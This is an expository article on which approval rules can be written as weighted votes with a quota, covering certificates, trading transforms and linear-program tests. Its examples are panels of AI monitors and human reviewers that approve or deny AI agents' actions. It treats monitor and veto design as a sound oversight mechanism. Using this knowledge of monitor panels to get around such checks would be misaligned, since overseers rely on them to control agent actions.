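# Which approval rules for panels of AI monitors and human reviewers can be written as weighted votes with a quota

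## Approval rules, approving groups and weights

An approval panel is a set of reviewers who each give a yes-or-no verdict on a proposed action, together with a rule that turns the verdicts into one decision. Parliaments, courts and company boards have long worked this way. Panels can also check AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Some of the reviewers may themselves be AI systems. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a separate agent in OpenAI's coding tool Codex can approve or deny risky requests in the user's place. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests one reviewer for low-risk changes and a stricter standard, possibly several reviewers, for payments, data deletions and external messages.

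Take a panel of two AI monitors, M1 and M2, and two human reviewers, H1 and H2. An agent wants to delete an old database, and the panel decides whether the deletion goes ahead. The organisation might choose any of these rules:

- **Three-of-four:** any three members must approve.
- **Human-led:** both humans must approve, or one human and both monitors.
- **One-of-each:** at least one human and at least one monitor must approve.

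Such a panel can use a points system. Each member gets some points, a computer adds up the points of those who approve, and the action goes ahead if the total reaches a pass mark. For the three-of-four rule, each member can have 1 point, with a pass mark of 3. For the human-led rule, each human can have 2 points and each monitor 1, with a pass mark of 4. Two humans reach 4, as do one human and two monitors, but one human and one monitor have only 3. No choice of points and pass mark can produce the one-of-each rule. Whether a points system can express a given rule is a mathematical question with an exact answer.

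### Approving groups and failing groups

A *member* is one AI monitor or human reviewer on the panel. An *approval rule* lists which sets of approving members are enough for the panel to approve, with the condition that an extra member's approval never turns the panel's approval into a rejection. The rule sorts all possible sets of members into *approving groups*, whose approvals are enough, and *failing groups*, whose approvals are not. A panel of four has 16 such sets, including the empty set and the full panel. Definitions usually exclude the rule that passes everything and the rule that passes nothing. Gvozdeva and Slinko (2009) call this the non-triviality assumption in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*.

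The human-led rule has six approving groups. Three of them are *minimal*, meaning that they are no longer approving groups if any member is removed: {H1, H2}, {H1, M1, M2} and {H2, M1, M2}. Each of the other three is a minimal group with extra members added, so the minimal groups describe the rule completely.

*Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (Freixas and Kurz, 2013) gives the standard definitions for a few kinds of member. A member with a *veto* belongs to every approving group. A *null* member belongs to no minimal approving group, so that member's verdict never matters. A *dictator* is the only member of the only minimal approving group, which makes everyone else null. Members who can trade places in any group without changing the outcome form a *member class*. Under the human-led rule, H1 and H2 form one class, and M1 and M2 form another.

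Two published designs for AI oversight fit this vocabulary. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) proposes automated verifiers for changes to wireless networks and requires approval from every verifier that votes, so each of them has a veto. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives selected evaluators a veto, requires at least *k* approvals, and rejects an action that receives *r* rejections. If all *n* evaluators answer yes or no, having fewer than *r* rejections is the same as having at least *n* − *r* + 1 approvals. An action then passes if every veto holder approves and the total number of approvals is at least the larger of *k* and *n* − *r* + 1. Both designs also allow escalation, which counts as a failure here because the action does not yet go ahead.

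### Why an extra approval must not hurt

Real institutions have broken the condition on extra approvals, even though it seems obvious. Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom every judge had found guilty. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows why such a rule can be reasonable. The paper models a police line-up that normally works but on rare occasions steers every witness towards the suspect, guilty or not. Each new identification supports guilt, but a long unanimous run also suggests that the line-up is faulty. If one line-up in 10,000 has this fault, the probability of guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and is lower with ten than with three.

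The same worry applies to a panel whose monitors run on the same model and may share a blind spot. But suppose the organisation writes this worry into the rule, so that a panel of three lets an action through only when exactly two members approve. If two members approve an action, the third can then stop it by approving it too. The rule also cannot be written as a weighted vote, even with negative weights. A's weight would have to be positive, because adding A's approval to B's turns a no into a yes, and also negative, because adding A's approval to those of B and C turns a yes into a no. An organisation that distrusts unanimity would do better to keep its approval rule and send unanimous cases to a separate audit.

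### Weights and quotas

A *weighted rule* is an approval rule defined by a non-negative weight for each member and a positive *quota*. The action passes exactly when the weights of the approving members add up to at least the quota. The usual notation is [quota; weights].

The simplest rules treat all members alike. Approval by any two of three members is [2; 1, 1, 1], and approval by any *k* of *n* members, the *k-of-n rule*, is [*k*; 1, …, 1]. Unanimity is the *k-of-n rule* with *k* equal to *n*.

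A panel of one human and two monitors gives the human a veto if approval requires the human and at least one monitor. This rule can be written as [3; 2, 1, 1], with a quota of 3, a weight of 2 for the human and a weight of 1 for each monitor. The human and one monitor together reach 3, but the two monitors without the human reach only 2, as does the human alone. In general, a member has a veto exactly when the other members' weights add up to less than the quota.

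The weights and quota can always be whole numbers. A panel has finitely many groups, so there is a gap between the weight of the lightest approving group and that of the heaviest failing group. As *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) points out, this gap makes it possible to shift the weights and the quota slightly until all of them are fractions, without changing the outcome for any group. Multiplying them all by a common denominator then gives whole numbers.

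### When two sides both approve, or both fail

A split divides the panel into two sides, with each member on exactly one side. A rule is *proper* if at most one side of every split is an approving group, and *strong* if at least one side is. A rule that is both is *decisive*. Exactly one side of every split is then an approving group, so exactly half of all possible groups are approving groups.

The one-of-each rule has neither property. The groups {H1, M1} and {H2, M2} share no members and both can approve, while neither {H1, H2} nor {M1, M2} can. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, use a rule of the same form to introduce the two properties.

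A rule that is not proper can let one half of the panel approve switching a service off and the other half approve switching it back on, each without asking the other. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* describes such a situation, in which two sides take turns changing the status quo, as very unpleasant and unstable. Objections to rules that are not strong tend to be milder. *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem* (2013) quotes the complaint that they leave some issues unresolved, and calls it a less vigorous argument. This complaint matters little for a panel that guards against harmful actions, since an unresolved request does not go ahead. It matters more when the panel must choose between two options and cannot choose to do nothing.

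Blocking an action often takes fewer members than approving it. A set of members can *block* if the remaining members form a failing group. The blocking sets form an approval rule called the *dual* of the original. *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games* (O'Dwyer and Slinko, 2016) also defines the dual as the complements of the failing groups.

If the original rule has whole-number weights with total *T* and a quota of *q*, its dual has the same weights and a quota of *T* − *q* + 1. Let *w* be the combined weight of the members who refuse. They block the action when the weight of the others, *T* − *w*, is less than *q*. With whole numbers, that means *T* − *w* is at most *q* − 1, so *w* is at least *T* − *q* + 1. *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* (Béal, Deschamps and colleagues, 2021) states the same formula.

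For the human-led rule [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] the total weight is 6, so the dual is [3; 2, 2, 1, 1]. One human and one monitor can block together, but the two monitors cannot. The "plus one" requires the weights and quota to be whole numbers. When the weights are fractions that add up to 1, as in *Bounds for the diameter of the weight polytope* (2018), the blocking quota is 1 − *q* plus a sufficiently small amount.

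| Rule | Weights | Can two separate groups both approve? | Can both sides of a split fail? | Smallest sets that can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | [2; 1, 1, 1] | No | No | Any two |
| Any two of four | [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] | Yes | No | Any three |
| Any three of four | [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] | No | Yes | Any two |
| Human-led | [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] | No | Yes | Both humans, or one human and one monitor |
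| One-of-each | None | Yes | Yes | Both humans, or both monitors |

In a proper rule every approving group can also block, and in a strong rule every blocking set can also approve. A decisive rule is both proper and strong, so it is its own dual, as two-of-three is. Four equal members cannot have a decisive rule, because in a two-two split either both sides can approve or neither can. Giving one member two votes makes a decisive rule possible. Under [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], that member needs one ally to approve, and the other three can approve together.

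### Different weights, same rule

The weights of a rule are never unique, since doubling all the weights and the quota gives the same rule. Very unequal weights can also give members equal influence. In [51; 49, 49, 2], no member reaches the quota of 51 alone, but any two members do. The two large members have 98 together, and either of them has exactly 51 with the small member. The rule is therefore the same as [2; 1, 1, 1], and the member with weight 2 has as much influence as a member with weight 49. *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) gives the same example in fractions, and Valentiner and Volić point out that [5; 4, 3, 2] is also two-of-three.

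With a suitable quota, three weights produce the two-of-three rule exactly when each member holds less than half of the total weight. The quota has to fit between the heaviest member's weight and the combined weight of the other two, so the heaviest member must weigh less than the other two together.

A list of weights reveals very little about each voter's influence unless the quota is also given. Béal and colleagues describe a council of three French municipalities that existed from 1992 to 2005, in which they held 7, 5 and 3 seats. Decisions needed a majority, 8 of the 15 seats. Any two municipalities could reach that, so all three had equal influence, even though the largest had more than twice as many seats as the smallest. With the same seats, a quota of 9 or 10 would have given the largest municipality a veto, a quota of 11 or 12 would have left the smallest with no influence, and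 a quota of 13 or more would have required all three to agree.

A member with positive weight can still have no effect on the outcome. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* gives the example of a county whose five cities have weights 7, 4, 3, 3 and 1, with a quota of 10. The minimal approving groups are the largest city with any one of the next three, or those three together. The smallest city is in none of them, so its vote never matters, and the other four cities have the rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] from above. In [51; 47, 46, 5, 2], an example from *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015), the member with weight 2 is also null, although a member with weight 2 had as much say as each of the others in [51; 49, 49, 2].

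Calculations by Béal and colleagues suggest that misleading weights become more likely as the number of members grows, but they also occur in small panels. Béal and colleagues prove that if a panel has three or four members and all their weights differ, at least two members must be interchangeable. An organisation that gives its four reviewers weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 to reflect how much it trusts each one will therefore not get four levels of influence, whatever quota it picks. Every weighted rule can be written with equal weights for interchangeable members, so the organisation can at least avoid implying differences in influence that don't exist.

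### The same object in other fields

Mathematicians have studied approval rules under several names. In game theory they are *simple games*, the members are players or voters, and approving and failing groups are winning and losing coalitions. In the theory of logic circuits and neural networks, an approval rule is a monotone Boolean function, and a weighted rule is a *threshold function*. In cryptography, a secret-sharing scheme splits a secret, such as a key, among several people so that only certain groups can recover it. Cryptographers call the list of those groups an *access structure*. *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes* (2013) traces the weighted version to work by Shamir and Blakley in 1979. In *Hierarchical Simple Games* (2011), Gvozdeva, Hameed and Slinko had both "human and artificial societies" in mind when they studied actions that only certain groups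 may take. Results carry over from one field to another, and *Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) includes a dictionary for translating them.

Researchers in all of these fields study when weights exist, partly because weights can describe a rule briefly. If abstentions are ignored, the United Nations Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. This rule has 210 minimal approving groups, one for each choice of four non-permanent members out of ten. It can be written in one line as a weight of 7 for each permanent member, a weight of 1 for each of the others, and a quota of 39. Without one permanent member, the remaining fourteen have a total weight of only 38.

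A weighted rule is also quick to compute, with one addition per approval and one comparison at the end, which makes it easy to audit. If the log of an AI agent's actions includes the verdicts, the weights and the quota, anyone can redo the sum and confirm that the panel let through only the actions that met the quota. To check that the weights express the rule the organisation wanted, the auditor should look at the minimal approving groups, because the weights alone can mislead. In [51; 49, 49, 2], for example, any two members can approve an action despite their unequal weights.

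## Trading transforms: the exact test for whether weights exist

No weights and quota can reproduce the one-of-each rule, which requires at least one human and at least one monitor. Swapping two members is enough to prove this. The groups {M1, H1} and {M2, H2} can both approve, but if H1 and M2 change places, the same four members form {M1, M2} and {H1, H2}, which both fail.

Suppose that weights did exist. Call them *m1*, *m2*, *h1* and *h2*, and call the quota *q*. The approving groups must reach the quota and the failing groups must fall short of it:

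- *m1* + *h1* ≥ *q*
- *m2* + *h2* ≥ *q*
- *m1* + *m2* < *q*
- *h1* + *h2* < *q*

Adding the inequalities for the approving groups shows that the four weights total at least 2*q*. Adding those for the failing groups shows that the same four weights total less than 2*q*, which is a contradiction. The contradiction arises whatever the weights are, including fractions and negative numbers, so no choice of weights works.

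### Trading transforms and certificates

A *trading transform* rearranges the members of a list of groups X1, …, X*k* into a new list of equally many groups Y1, …, Y*k*, so that each member belongs to as many Y groups as X groups. The same group may appear several times in a list, and the order of the groups does not matter. Groups may change size, because one member can be traded for two or more.

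A *certificate* is a trading transform that starts with only approving groups and ends with only failing groups. The exchange of H1 and M2 is a certificate, and its length is 2 because it starts with two approving groups.

Canada's rule for amending its constitution has a certificate with an uneven exchange. Since 1982 an amendment has needed the approval of at least seven of the ten provinces, and these must have at least half of the country's population. Freixas and colleagues use an old census in which Ontario had 34% of the population, Quebec 29%, and the other eight provinces 37% together. Two groups that can pass an amendment are:

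- Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, with 62% of the population;
- Ontario, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Prince Edward Island, with 55%.

If Quebec's group trades British Columbia and Alberta to the other group for Ontario, it has 80% of the population but only six provinces. The other group then has eight provinces but only 37% of the population. Both groups now fail, so no weights for the provinces can express the rule.

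This certificate is easier to see if we count provinces by type, with Ontario and Quebec as large and the other eight as small. With these census figures, seven provinces have half of the population exactly when they include at least one large province. Each of the two approving groups has one large province and six small ones. After the exchange, one group has two large provinces and four small ones, and the other has eight small ones. The totals are two large and twelve small provinces both before and after the exchange. Freixas and colleagues prove that whenever the totals match for every member class, some assignment of actual members makes the exchange work. A search for certificates therefore only needs to track how many members of each class a group contains.

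### The characterisation theorem

Finding a certificate proves that a rule has no weights. The converse also holds, which gives an exact test: *an approval rule is a weighted rule exactly when it has no certificate.*

Freixas and colleagues credit an equivalent theorem to Calvin Elgot and C. K. Chow, who worked on threshold logic around 1960, when engineers wanted to know which logical functions a single threshold device could compute. Elgot's *Truth functions realizable by single threshold organs* (1961) studied two chains of conditions that every such function must meet, and reported that one of the chains was also sufficient. In threshold logic, a function without a certificate is called *asummable*.

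Alan Taylor and William Zwicker, who studied voting, later found the theorem independently, in 1992, and stated it in terms of trades between groups. They also showed that for a panel of a given size, checking certificates up to a certain length is enough. Their book *Simple Games* (2000) combines new theorems with results from threshold logic for readers in game theory.

One direction of the theorem follows from the same addition as in the one-of-each example. Suppose a rule has weights and a quota *q*, and also a certificate that turns *k* approving groups into *k* failing groups. Each approving group weighs at least *q* and each failing group weighs less than *q*, so the approving groups together weigh at least *kq* and the failing groups together weigh less than *kq*. But the two totals must be equal, because each member appears in the same number of approving groups as failing groups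 and so adds the same weight to both totals. A rule therefore cannot have both weights and a certificate.

The theorem also has a geometric form. Each group can be written as a point with one coordinate per member, which is 1 if the member is in the group and 0 if not. The 16 groups of a four-member panel are then the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and weights and a quota define a flat surface that separates the approving corners from the failing corners. Under the one-of-each rule, the midpoint of the approving corners {M1, H1} and {M2, H2} is the centre of the cube, which is also the midpoint of the failing corners {M1, M2} and {H1, H2}. No flat surface can therefore separate the approving corners from the failing ones.

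### Why a rule without a certificate has weights

The other direction is harder because the proof has to show that weights exist, given only that there is no certificate. Gvozdeva and Slinko prove it in three steps, using a result about systems of linear inequalities.

**The rule can be turned into inequalities.** In a weighted rule, every approving group X outweighs every failing group Y. Each pair therefore gives an inequality in which a member's weight has the coefficient 1 if the member is only in X, −1 if only in Y, and 0 otherwise. Under the one-of-each rule, for example, {M1, H1} must outweigh {M1, M2}, so *h1* − *m2* > 0.

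If some numbers satisfy all of these inequalities, the rule is weighted. The quota can be the weight of the lightest approving group, because every failing group weighs less than that. This quota is positive, since the empty group fails and weighs 0.

Some of the numbers may be negative, which the definition of a weighted rule does not allow. Gvozdeva and Slinko point out that if these are reset to 0, every approving group still outweighs every failing group. Suppose member *a* has a negative weight, X is an approving group and Y is a failing group. X still approves if *a* joins it, and Y still fails if *a* leaves it, so X with *a* outweighs Y without *a*. Raising *a*'s weight to 0 widens that gap. Since *a* then adds nothing to either group's weight, X outweighs Y whether or not *a* belongs to either.

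**Apply the theorem of the alternative.** Write the coefficients of each inequality as a list of numbers, or vector. For any finite collection of vectors with whole-number entries, exactly one of two things is true:

- some weights make the weighted sum of the entries positive for every vector;
- some of the vectors, each repeated a suitable number of times, add up to zero in every position.

Gvozdeva and Slinko treat this result as folklore, and textbooks often call it Gordan's theorem. The two alternatives cannot both hold, because positive sums cannot add up to zero. The proof that one of them must hold uses the region formed by all weighted averages of the vectors, treated as points in space. Suppose this region does not contain the origin, and let *p* be its point nearest to the origin. For every vector *v*, the product *v* · *p* (multiply the matching entries and add) is at least *p*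 · *p*, which is positive. Otherwise, a small step from *p* towards *v* would reach a point of the region nearer to the origin. The entries of *p* therefore serve as the weights.

If the region does contain the origin, some average of the vectors is zero. When such an average uses as few vectors as possible, the equations determine its coefficients uniquely. The equations contain only whole numbers, so the coefficients are fractions. Multiplying them by a common denominator gives whole numbers, and these are the numbers of times each vector is repeated.

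If a rule has no weights, the theorem of the alternative gives whole-number multipliers that make its vectors add up to zero. Each vector came from an approving group X and a failing group Y. If its multiplier is 3, we write X three times in a list of approving groups and Y three times in a list of failing groups. Doing this for every vector produces two lists of equal length. Because the entries for each member add up to zero, each member appears equally often in both lists. The lists therefore form a certificate, which completes the proof.

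The proof assumes that extra approvals never hurt, but it uses this condition only to remove negative weights. If negative weights are allowed, the theorem also applies to rules that break the condition, such as approval by exactly two of three members. Under that rule, the groups {A, B} and {A, C} approve, but a trade turns them into {A, B, C} and {A}, which both fail, so the rule can't be written as a weighted vote even with negative weights.

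A certificate also determines how often each member agrees with the panel. Suppose each listed group corresponds to one case, in which exactly that group's members approve, and the panel meets these cases equally often. A member who appears in *r* of the *k* approving groups agrees with the panel in *r* of the *k* approved cases. The same member is absent from *k* − *r* of the failing groups, and so agrees with the panel in *k* − *r* of the rejected cases. Every member therefore agrees with the panel in *k* of the 2*k* cases, which is exactly half.

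Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, use counts of this kind to define a criterion. They start with a set of probability distributions over the voters' preferences, and call a rule robust if under each distribution at least one voter agrees with the outcome more than half of the time. They prove that a rule is robust only if there are non-negative weights for which the weighted average of the voters' rates of agreement stays above one half under every distribution in the set. If the set contains every possible distribution, the side that gets its way must have more than half of the weight in every case. This is stricter than requiring that the rule can be written with weights and a quota. Three-of-four can be written that way but isn't robust, because in a two-two split the two members who refuse get their way with only half of the weight.

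### The test as a linear program

To apply the theorem, nobody has to search through trades by hand. A linear program, a standard computer method for solving systems of linear inequalities, finds either weights or a certificate:

1. List the minimal approving groups and the maximal failing groups. A failing group is *maximal* if adding any other member turns it into an approving group.
2. Treat the members' weights and the quota *q* as unknowns. Require each minimal approving group to weigh at least *q*, each maximal failing group to weigh at most *q* − 1, and every weight to be at least 0.
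3. Solve the system.
4. If it has a solution, multiply the weights and the quota by a common denominator to get whole numbers.
5. If it has no solution, take the multipliers with which the solver proves this, scale them to whole numbers, and read off a certificate.

The two short lists are enough because the weights cannot be negative. Every approving group contains a minimal one, so it weighs at least as much, and every failing group lies inside a maximal one, so it weighs at most as much. The gap of 1 between *q* and *q* − 1 replaces the strict inequality "less than *q*", which solvers cannot handle directly. This excludes no rule, since multiplying all the weights and the quota by a large enough number widens any gap to at least 1.

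Kurz (2011), in *On Minimum Sum Representations for Weighted Voting Games*, points out that making the quota an unknown keeps the program small. Each group is compared with the quota, which takes one inequality per group instead of one for every pair of an approving and a failing group. The United Nations Security Council has 210 minimal approving groups and 125 maximal failing groups. Of the failing groups, five contain everyone except one permanent member, and 120 consist of the permanent members and three others. Comparing all pairs would take 26,250 inequalities, while comparing each group with the quota takes 335.

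Giving interchangeable members equal weights shrinks the program further. If two members are interchangeable, exchanging their weights produces another solution, and the average of the two solutions gives both members the same weight. For the Security Council this leaves three unknowns: a weight *p* for each permanent member, a weight *r* for each of the others, and the quota. There are also only three kinds of group to consider:

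- 5*p* + 4*r* ≥ *q*, for all permanent members and four others;
- 5*p* + 3*r* ≤ *q* − 1, for all permanent members and three others;
- 4*p* + 10*r* ≤ *q* − 1, for everyone except one permanent member.

The inequalities for groups with all five permanent members give *r* ≥ 1. Comparing the approving group with the group that lacks one permanent member gives *p* ≥ 6*r* + 1. The smallest choice, *r* = 1 and *p* = 7, gives the Security Council weights of 7 and 1, with a quota of 39.

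Solutions to these programs can contain fractions, but for small panels they rarely do. Kurz found that the weights were whole numbers for every weighted rule with up to seven members. With eight members, 280 of the more than 2.7 million weighted rules had fractional weights, all with denominators of 2.

For the one-of-each rule, the program has six inequalities:

- *m1* + *h1* ≥ *q*, *m1* + *h2* ≥ *q*, *m2* + *h1* ≥ *q* and *m2* + *h2* ≥ *q*, for the minimal approving groups;
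- *m1* + *m2* ≤ *q* − 1 and *h1* + *h2* ≤ *q* − 1, for the maximal failing groups.

This system has no solution. A solver proves this by finding *dual multipliers*, numbers that scale the inequalities so that they add up to a contradiction. It might assign 1 to {M1, H1}, {M2, H2}, {M1, M2} and {H1, H2}, and 0 to the other two groups. Adding the inequalities with multiplier 1 would require the four weights to total at least 2*q* and at most 2*q* − 2. Each group with multiplier 1 appears once in the certificate, so this is the exchange from the beginning of the section.

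A solver might instead give 1/2 to each of the four approving groups and 1 to each of the two failing groups. Doubling these numbers produces a certificate with one copy of each approving group and two copies of each failing group. Every member appears twice in each list, so the certificate is valid. But its length is 4, so a solver may not find the shortest certificate.

Sometimes a member appears more often in the failing groups than in the approving groups. Suppose an observer whose verdict never matters joins the panel. The minimal approving groups stay the same, so none of them includes the observer, but the maximal failing groups become {M1, M2, observer} and {H1, H2, observer}. Removing the observer from both failing groups makes the counts equal, and both groups still fail. This works in general, because removing a member never turns a failing group into an approving one. A member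 cannot appear more often in the approving groups, because a large enough weight for that member would then remove the contradiction.

An auditor can check either answer from the program without trusting the solver. To check weights, the auditor adds up the weight of every group on the two lists. To check a certificate, the auditor counts how often each member appears and confirms that the groups approve or fail as claimed. The check should use whole numbers, because solvers often work with rounded decimals.

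### A rule that passes the test

A panel might have a lead reviewer and three others, A, B and C. An action passes if the lead and at least one other reviewer approve it, or if A, B and C all do. The lead's weight is *x*, and the weights of A, B and C are *a*, *b* and *c*.

| Group | Under the rule | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and A | Approves | *x* + *a* ≥ *q* |
| Lead and B | Approves | *x* + *b* ≥ *q* |
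| Lead and C | Approves | *x* + *c* ≥ *q* |
| A, B and C | Approves | *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ *q* |
| Lead alone | Fails | *x* ≤ *q* − 1 |
| A and B | Fails | *a* + *b* ≤ *q* − 1 |
| A and C | Fails | *a* + *c* ≤ *q* − 1 |
| B and C | Fails | *b* + *c* ≤ *q* − 1 |

The lead and A together weigh at least *q*, while the lead alone weighs at most *q* − 1, so *a* is at least 1. Likewise, *b* and *c* are at least 1. A and B together fail, so *a* + *b* is at most *q* − 1. Since *x* + *a* is at least *q*, the lead's weight *x* is at least *b* + 1, and so at least 2. The quota is at least *x* + 1, because the lead alone fails, so it is at least 3.

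Setting every unknown to its lower limit gives *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, *x* = 2 and *q* = 3. These values satisfy all eight inequalities and give the familiar rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. Because each value is at its lower limit, no smaller whole-number weights or quota would work, though larger ones such as [5; 3, 2, 2, 2] do.

### Swaps and the influence order

Many rules cannot be written as weighted votes because they contain two members whose influence cannot be compared. Under the one-of-each rule, if only M1 has approved, H1's approval lets the action through and M2's does not, so H1 must have a larger weight than M2. If only H2 has approved, M2's approval lets the action through and H1's does not, so M2 must have a larger weight than H1. No weights can satisfy both requirements.

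The *influence order* makes this comparison precise. Member *a* stands *at least as high* as member *b* if, whenever a group containing neither of them approves after *b* joins, it also approves after *a* joins instead. If the reverse also holds, *a* and *b* are interchangeable and belong to the same member class. Otherwise, *a* stands *strictly higher*. Game theorists call this the desirability relation, and Freixas and colleagues trace it to John Isbell's work in the 1950s.

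A *ranked rule* is a rule under which any two members can be compared in the influence order. The order then puts the whole panel in a single ranking, with interchangeable members tied. Under the human-led rule, for example, the two humans tie for first and the two monitors tie for last.

Every weighted rule is ranked. Suppose member *a* weighs at least as much as member *b*. Any group that reaches the quota when *b* joins also reaches it when *a* joins instead, so *a* stands at least as high as *b*. One of any two weights is always at least as large as the other, so any two members can be compared.

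A member who stands strictly higher must therefore have a strictly larger weight. The converse is false, as [51; 49, 49, 2] shows.

In a *swap*, one group gives *a* to another group and receives *b* in return. A rule is *swap robust* if no swap between two approving groups makes both of them fail. Freixas and colleagues cite Taylor and Zwicker's theorem that the swap robust rules are exactly the ranked ones.

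If *a* and *b* cannot be compared, some group S approves with *a* as a member but fails when *b* takes its place, and some group T approves with *b* but fails when *a* takes its place. Swapping *a* and *b* between these two approving groups makes both fail. Conversely, if swapping *a* and *b* makes two approving groups fail, then *b* does not stand at least as high as *a*, because the group that lost *a* fails with *b* in its place. Likewise, *a* does not stand at least as high as *b*, because the group that lost *b* fails with *a* in its place, so the two members cannot be compared.

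A rule that fails the swap test treats some members as different in kind, so that one cannot stand in for the other. The one-of-each rule does this deliberately, to ensure that both a human and a monitor have approved. An organisation that wants this guarantee cannot carry out the rule with a single weighted vote.

### Finding the ranking by counting

Counting the approving groups that contain each member is a quick way to find the ranking. If *a* stands at least as high as *b*, then every approving group that contains *b* but not *a* still approves when *a* replaces *b*. So *a* belongs to at least as many approving groups as *b*, and the counts are equal only if the two are interchangeable. In the panel with a lead reviewer, the lead belongs to seven of the eight approving groups and each other reviewer belongs to five, so the lead ranks first and the others tie.

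We can also use the counts to show that a rule has no weights. The one-of-each rule has nine approving groups, and each member belongs to six of them. If the rule were ranked, these equal counts would make all four members interchangeable. But a monitor and a human are not interchangeable here, so the rule is not ranked and therefore has no weights.

Lapidot (1972), in *The Counting Vector of a Simple Game*, proved that no two different weighted rules have the same counts. Trading transforms give a short proof. Suppose two weighted rules have the same counts. One list contains the groups that approve only under the first rule, and another contains the groups that approve only under the second. Each member appears equally often in both lists, because the groups left out approve under both rules. If one list is shorter, we add empty groups to it until the lengths match. Every group in the longer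 list approves under one of the rules, and every group in the other list fails under that same rule. Unless both lists are empty, they form a certificate that this rule is not weighted, which contradicts the assumption. Both lists are therefore empty, and the two rules are the same.

Chow (1961), in *On the characterization of threshold functions*, had proved a related result that also uses the total number of approving groups. If two rules agree on that total and on the count for every member, then either both are weighted or neither is. This follows from the same argument. When the totals agree, the two lists have the same length with no need to add empty groups, so they form a certificate against both rules unless the rules are identical. Therefore, if either rule is weighted, the two rules must be the same.

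### Trades between more groups

A rule must be ranked to have weights, but being ranked is not always enough. Canada's amendment rule is ranked but has no weights. With the census figures above, Ontario and Quebec are interchangeable at the top, and the other eight provinces are interchangeable below them. No one-for-one swap between two approving groups can make both fail. The certificate exchanges Ontario for two smaller provinces, so a test limited to one-for-one swaps misses it. Elgot already knew that being ranked is enough for rules with up to five members.

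A stricter test allows any exchange between a limited number of groups. A rule is *k-trade robust* if it has no certificate that uses *k* or fewer approving groups. Every rule is 1-trade robust, because rearranging a single group leaves the same group. If a rule is 2-trade robust, no exchange between two approving groups can leave both unable to approve, whether members are traded one for one or one for several. A swap is a one-for-one exchange, so every 2-trade robust rule is ranked. Canada's rule is ranked but not 2-trade robust.

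The test gets stricter as *k* increases, and a rule is weighted exactly when it passes for every *k*. Some rules pass with two groups and fail only with three or more, so finding no certificate between two groups does not always show that a rule is weighted. The linear program avoids this problem because it checks certificates of every length at once.

A ranking still makes the test much shorter. If the program requires higher-ranked members to weigh at least as much as lower-ranked ones, many approving groups no longer need their own inequality. Canada's rule, for example, has 112 minimal approving groups. Half contain one large province and six small ones, and the other half contain both large provinces and five small ones. Replacing one large province in a group of the second kind with a small one gives a group of the first kind, which weighs no more. If every group of the first kind reaches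 the quota, so does every group of the second kind. When interchangeable provinces also have equal weights, one inequality covers all 112 groups.

Freixas and colleagues also prove that whenever a ranked rule with only two member classes has no weights, an exchange between two of its approving groups is enough to show it. This covers many panels in which all monitors are interchangeable and all humans are interchangeable.

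## Committees of up to five members: which rules have weights and how small the weights are

For small panels the question of which rules have weights was largely settled in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory. Gvozdeva and Slinko credit them with a result in three parts:

- every approval rule on up to three members is a weighted rule;
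- every proper rule and every strong rule on up to four members is a weighted rule;
- every decisive rule on up to five members is a weighted rule.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's "simple games" were all decisive, but later authors use the same name for approval rules in general. A reader who confuses the two meanings may wrongly conclude that every five-member rule has weights.

| Members | Does every rule have weights? | Every proper or strong rule? | Every decisive rule? |
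|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | Yes |

### The seven decisive rules on five members

Two rules have the same *type* if renaming the members turns one into the other. A committee of five members, A to E, has only seven types of decisive rule, and we can find them all with a short argument.

Suppose A can approve an action alone. Then the other four members cannot approve it without A, even if they all agree, because a decisive rule never lets both sides of a split approve. Every group without A is contained in those four, so it cannot approve the action either. A is therefore a dictator.

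Now suppose that nobody can approve alone. Every group of four then approves, because the remaining member cannot. That leaves the ten pairs and the ten groups of three. Each group of three approves exactly when the remaining pair does not, so a list of the approving pairs describes the whole rule.

Any two approving pairs must have a member in common. If AB and CD could both approve, so could CDE, and then both sides of the split between AB and CDE would approve. Pairs that all overlap either share one member, as AB, AC and AD do, or are the three pairs within a group of three, as AB, AC and BC are. Each member belongs to only four pairs, so the first case gives four patterns, and having no approving pairs gives a fifth. The group of three and the dictator bring the total to seven.

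| Approving pairs | Weights | What it takes to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair with A (A is a dictator) | [1; 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] | A |
| None | [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | Any three members |
| AB | [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] | A and B, or one of them with two others |
| AB, AC | [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] | A with B or C; A with D and E; or B and C with D or E |
| AB, AC, AD | [3; 2, 1, 1, 1, 0] | A with B, C or D, or those three together |
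| AB, AC, AD, AE | [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] | A with anyone, or the other four together |
| AB, AC, BC | [2; 1, 1, 1, 0, 0] | Any two of A, B and C |

In every row the total weight is one less than twice the quota, so exactly one side of each split reaches the quota. Adding up the weights of the pairs is therefore enough to check a row. *On the Enumeration of Majority Games* (Isbell, 1959) gives the same seven sets of weights without the zeros, and takes them from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

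A five-member panel that has to choose between two options, and cannot leave the matter open, can thus always use a weighted vote.

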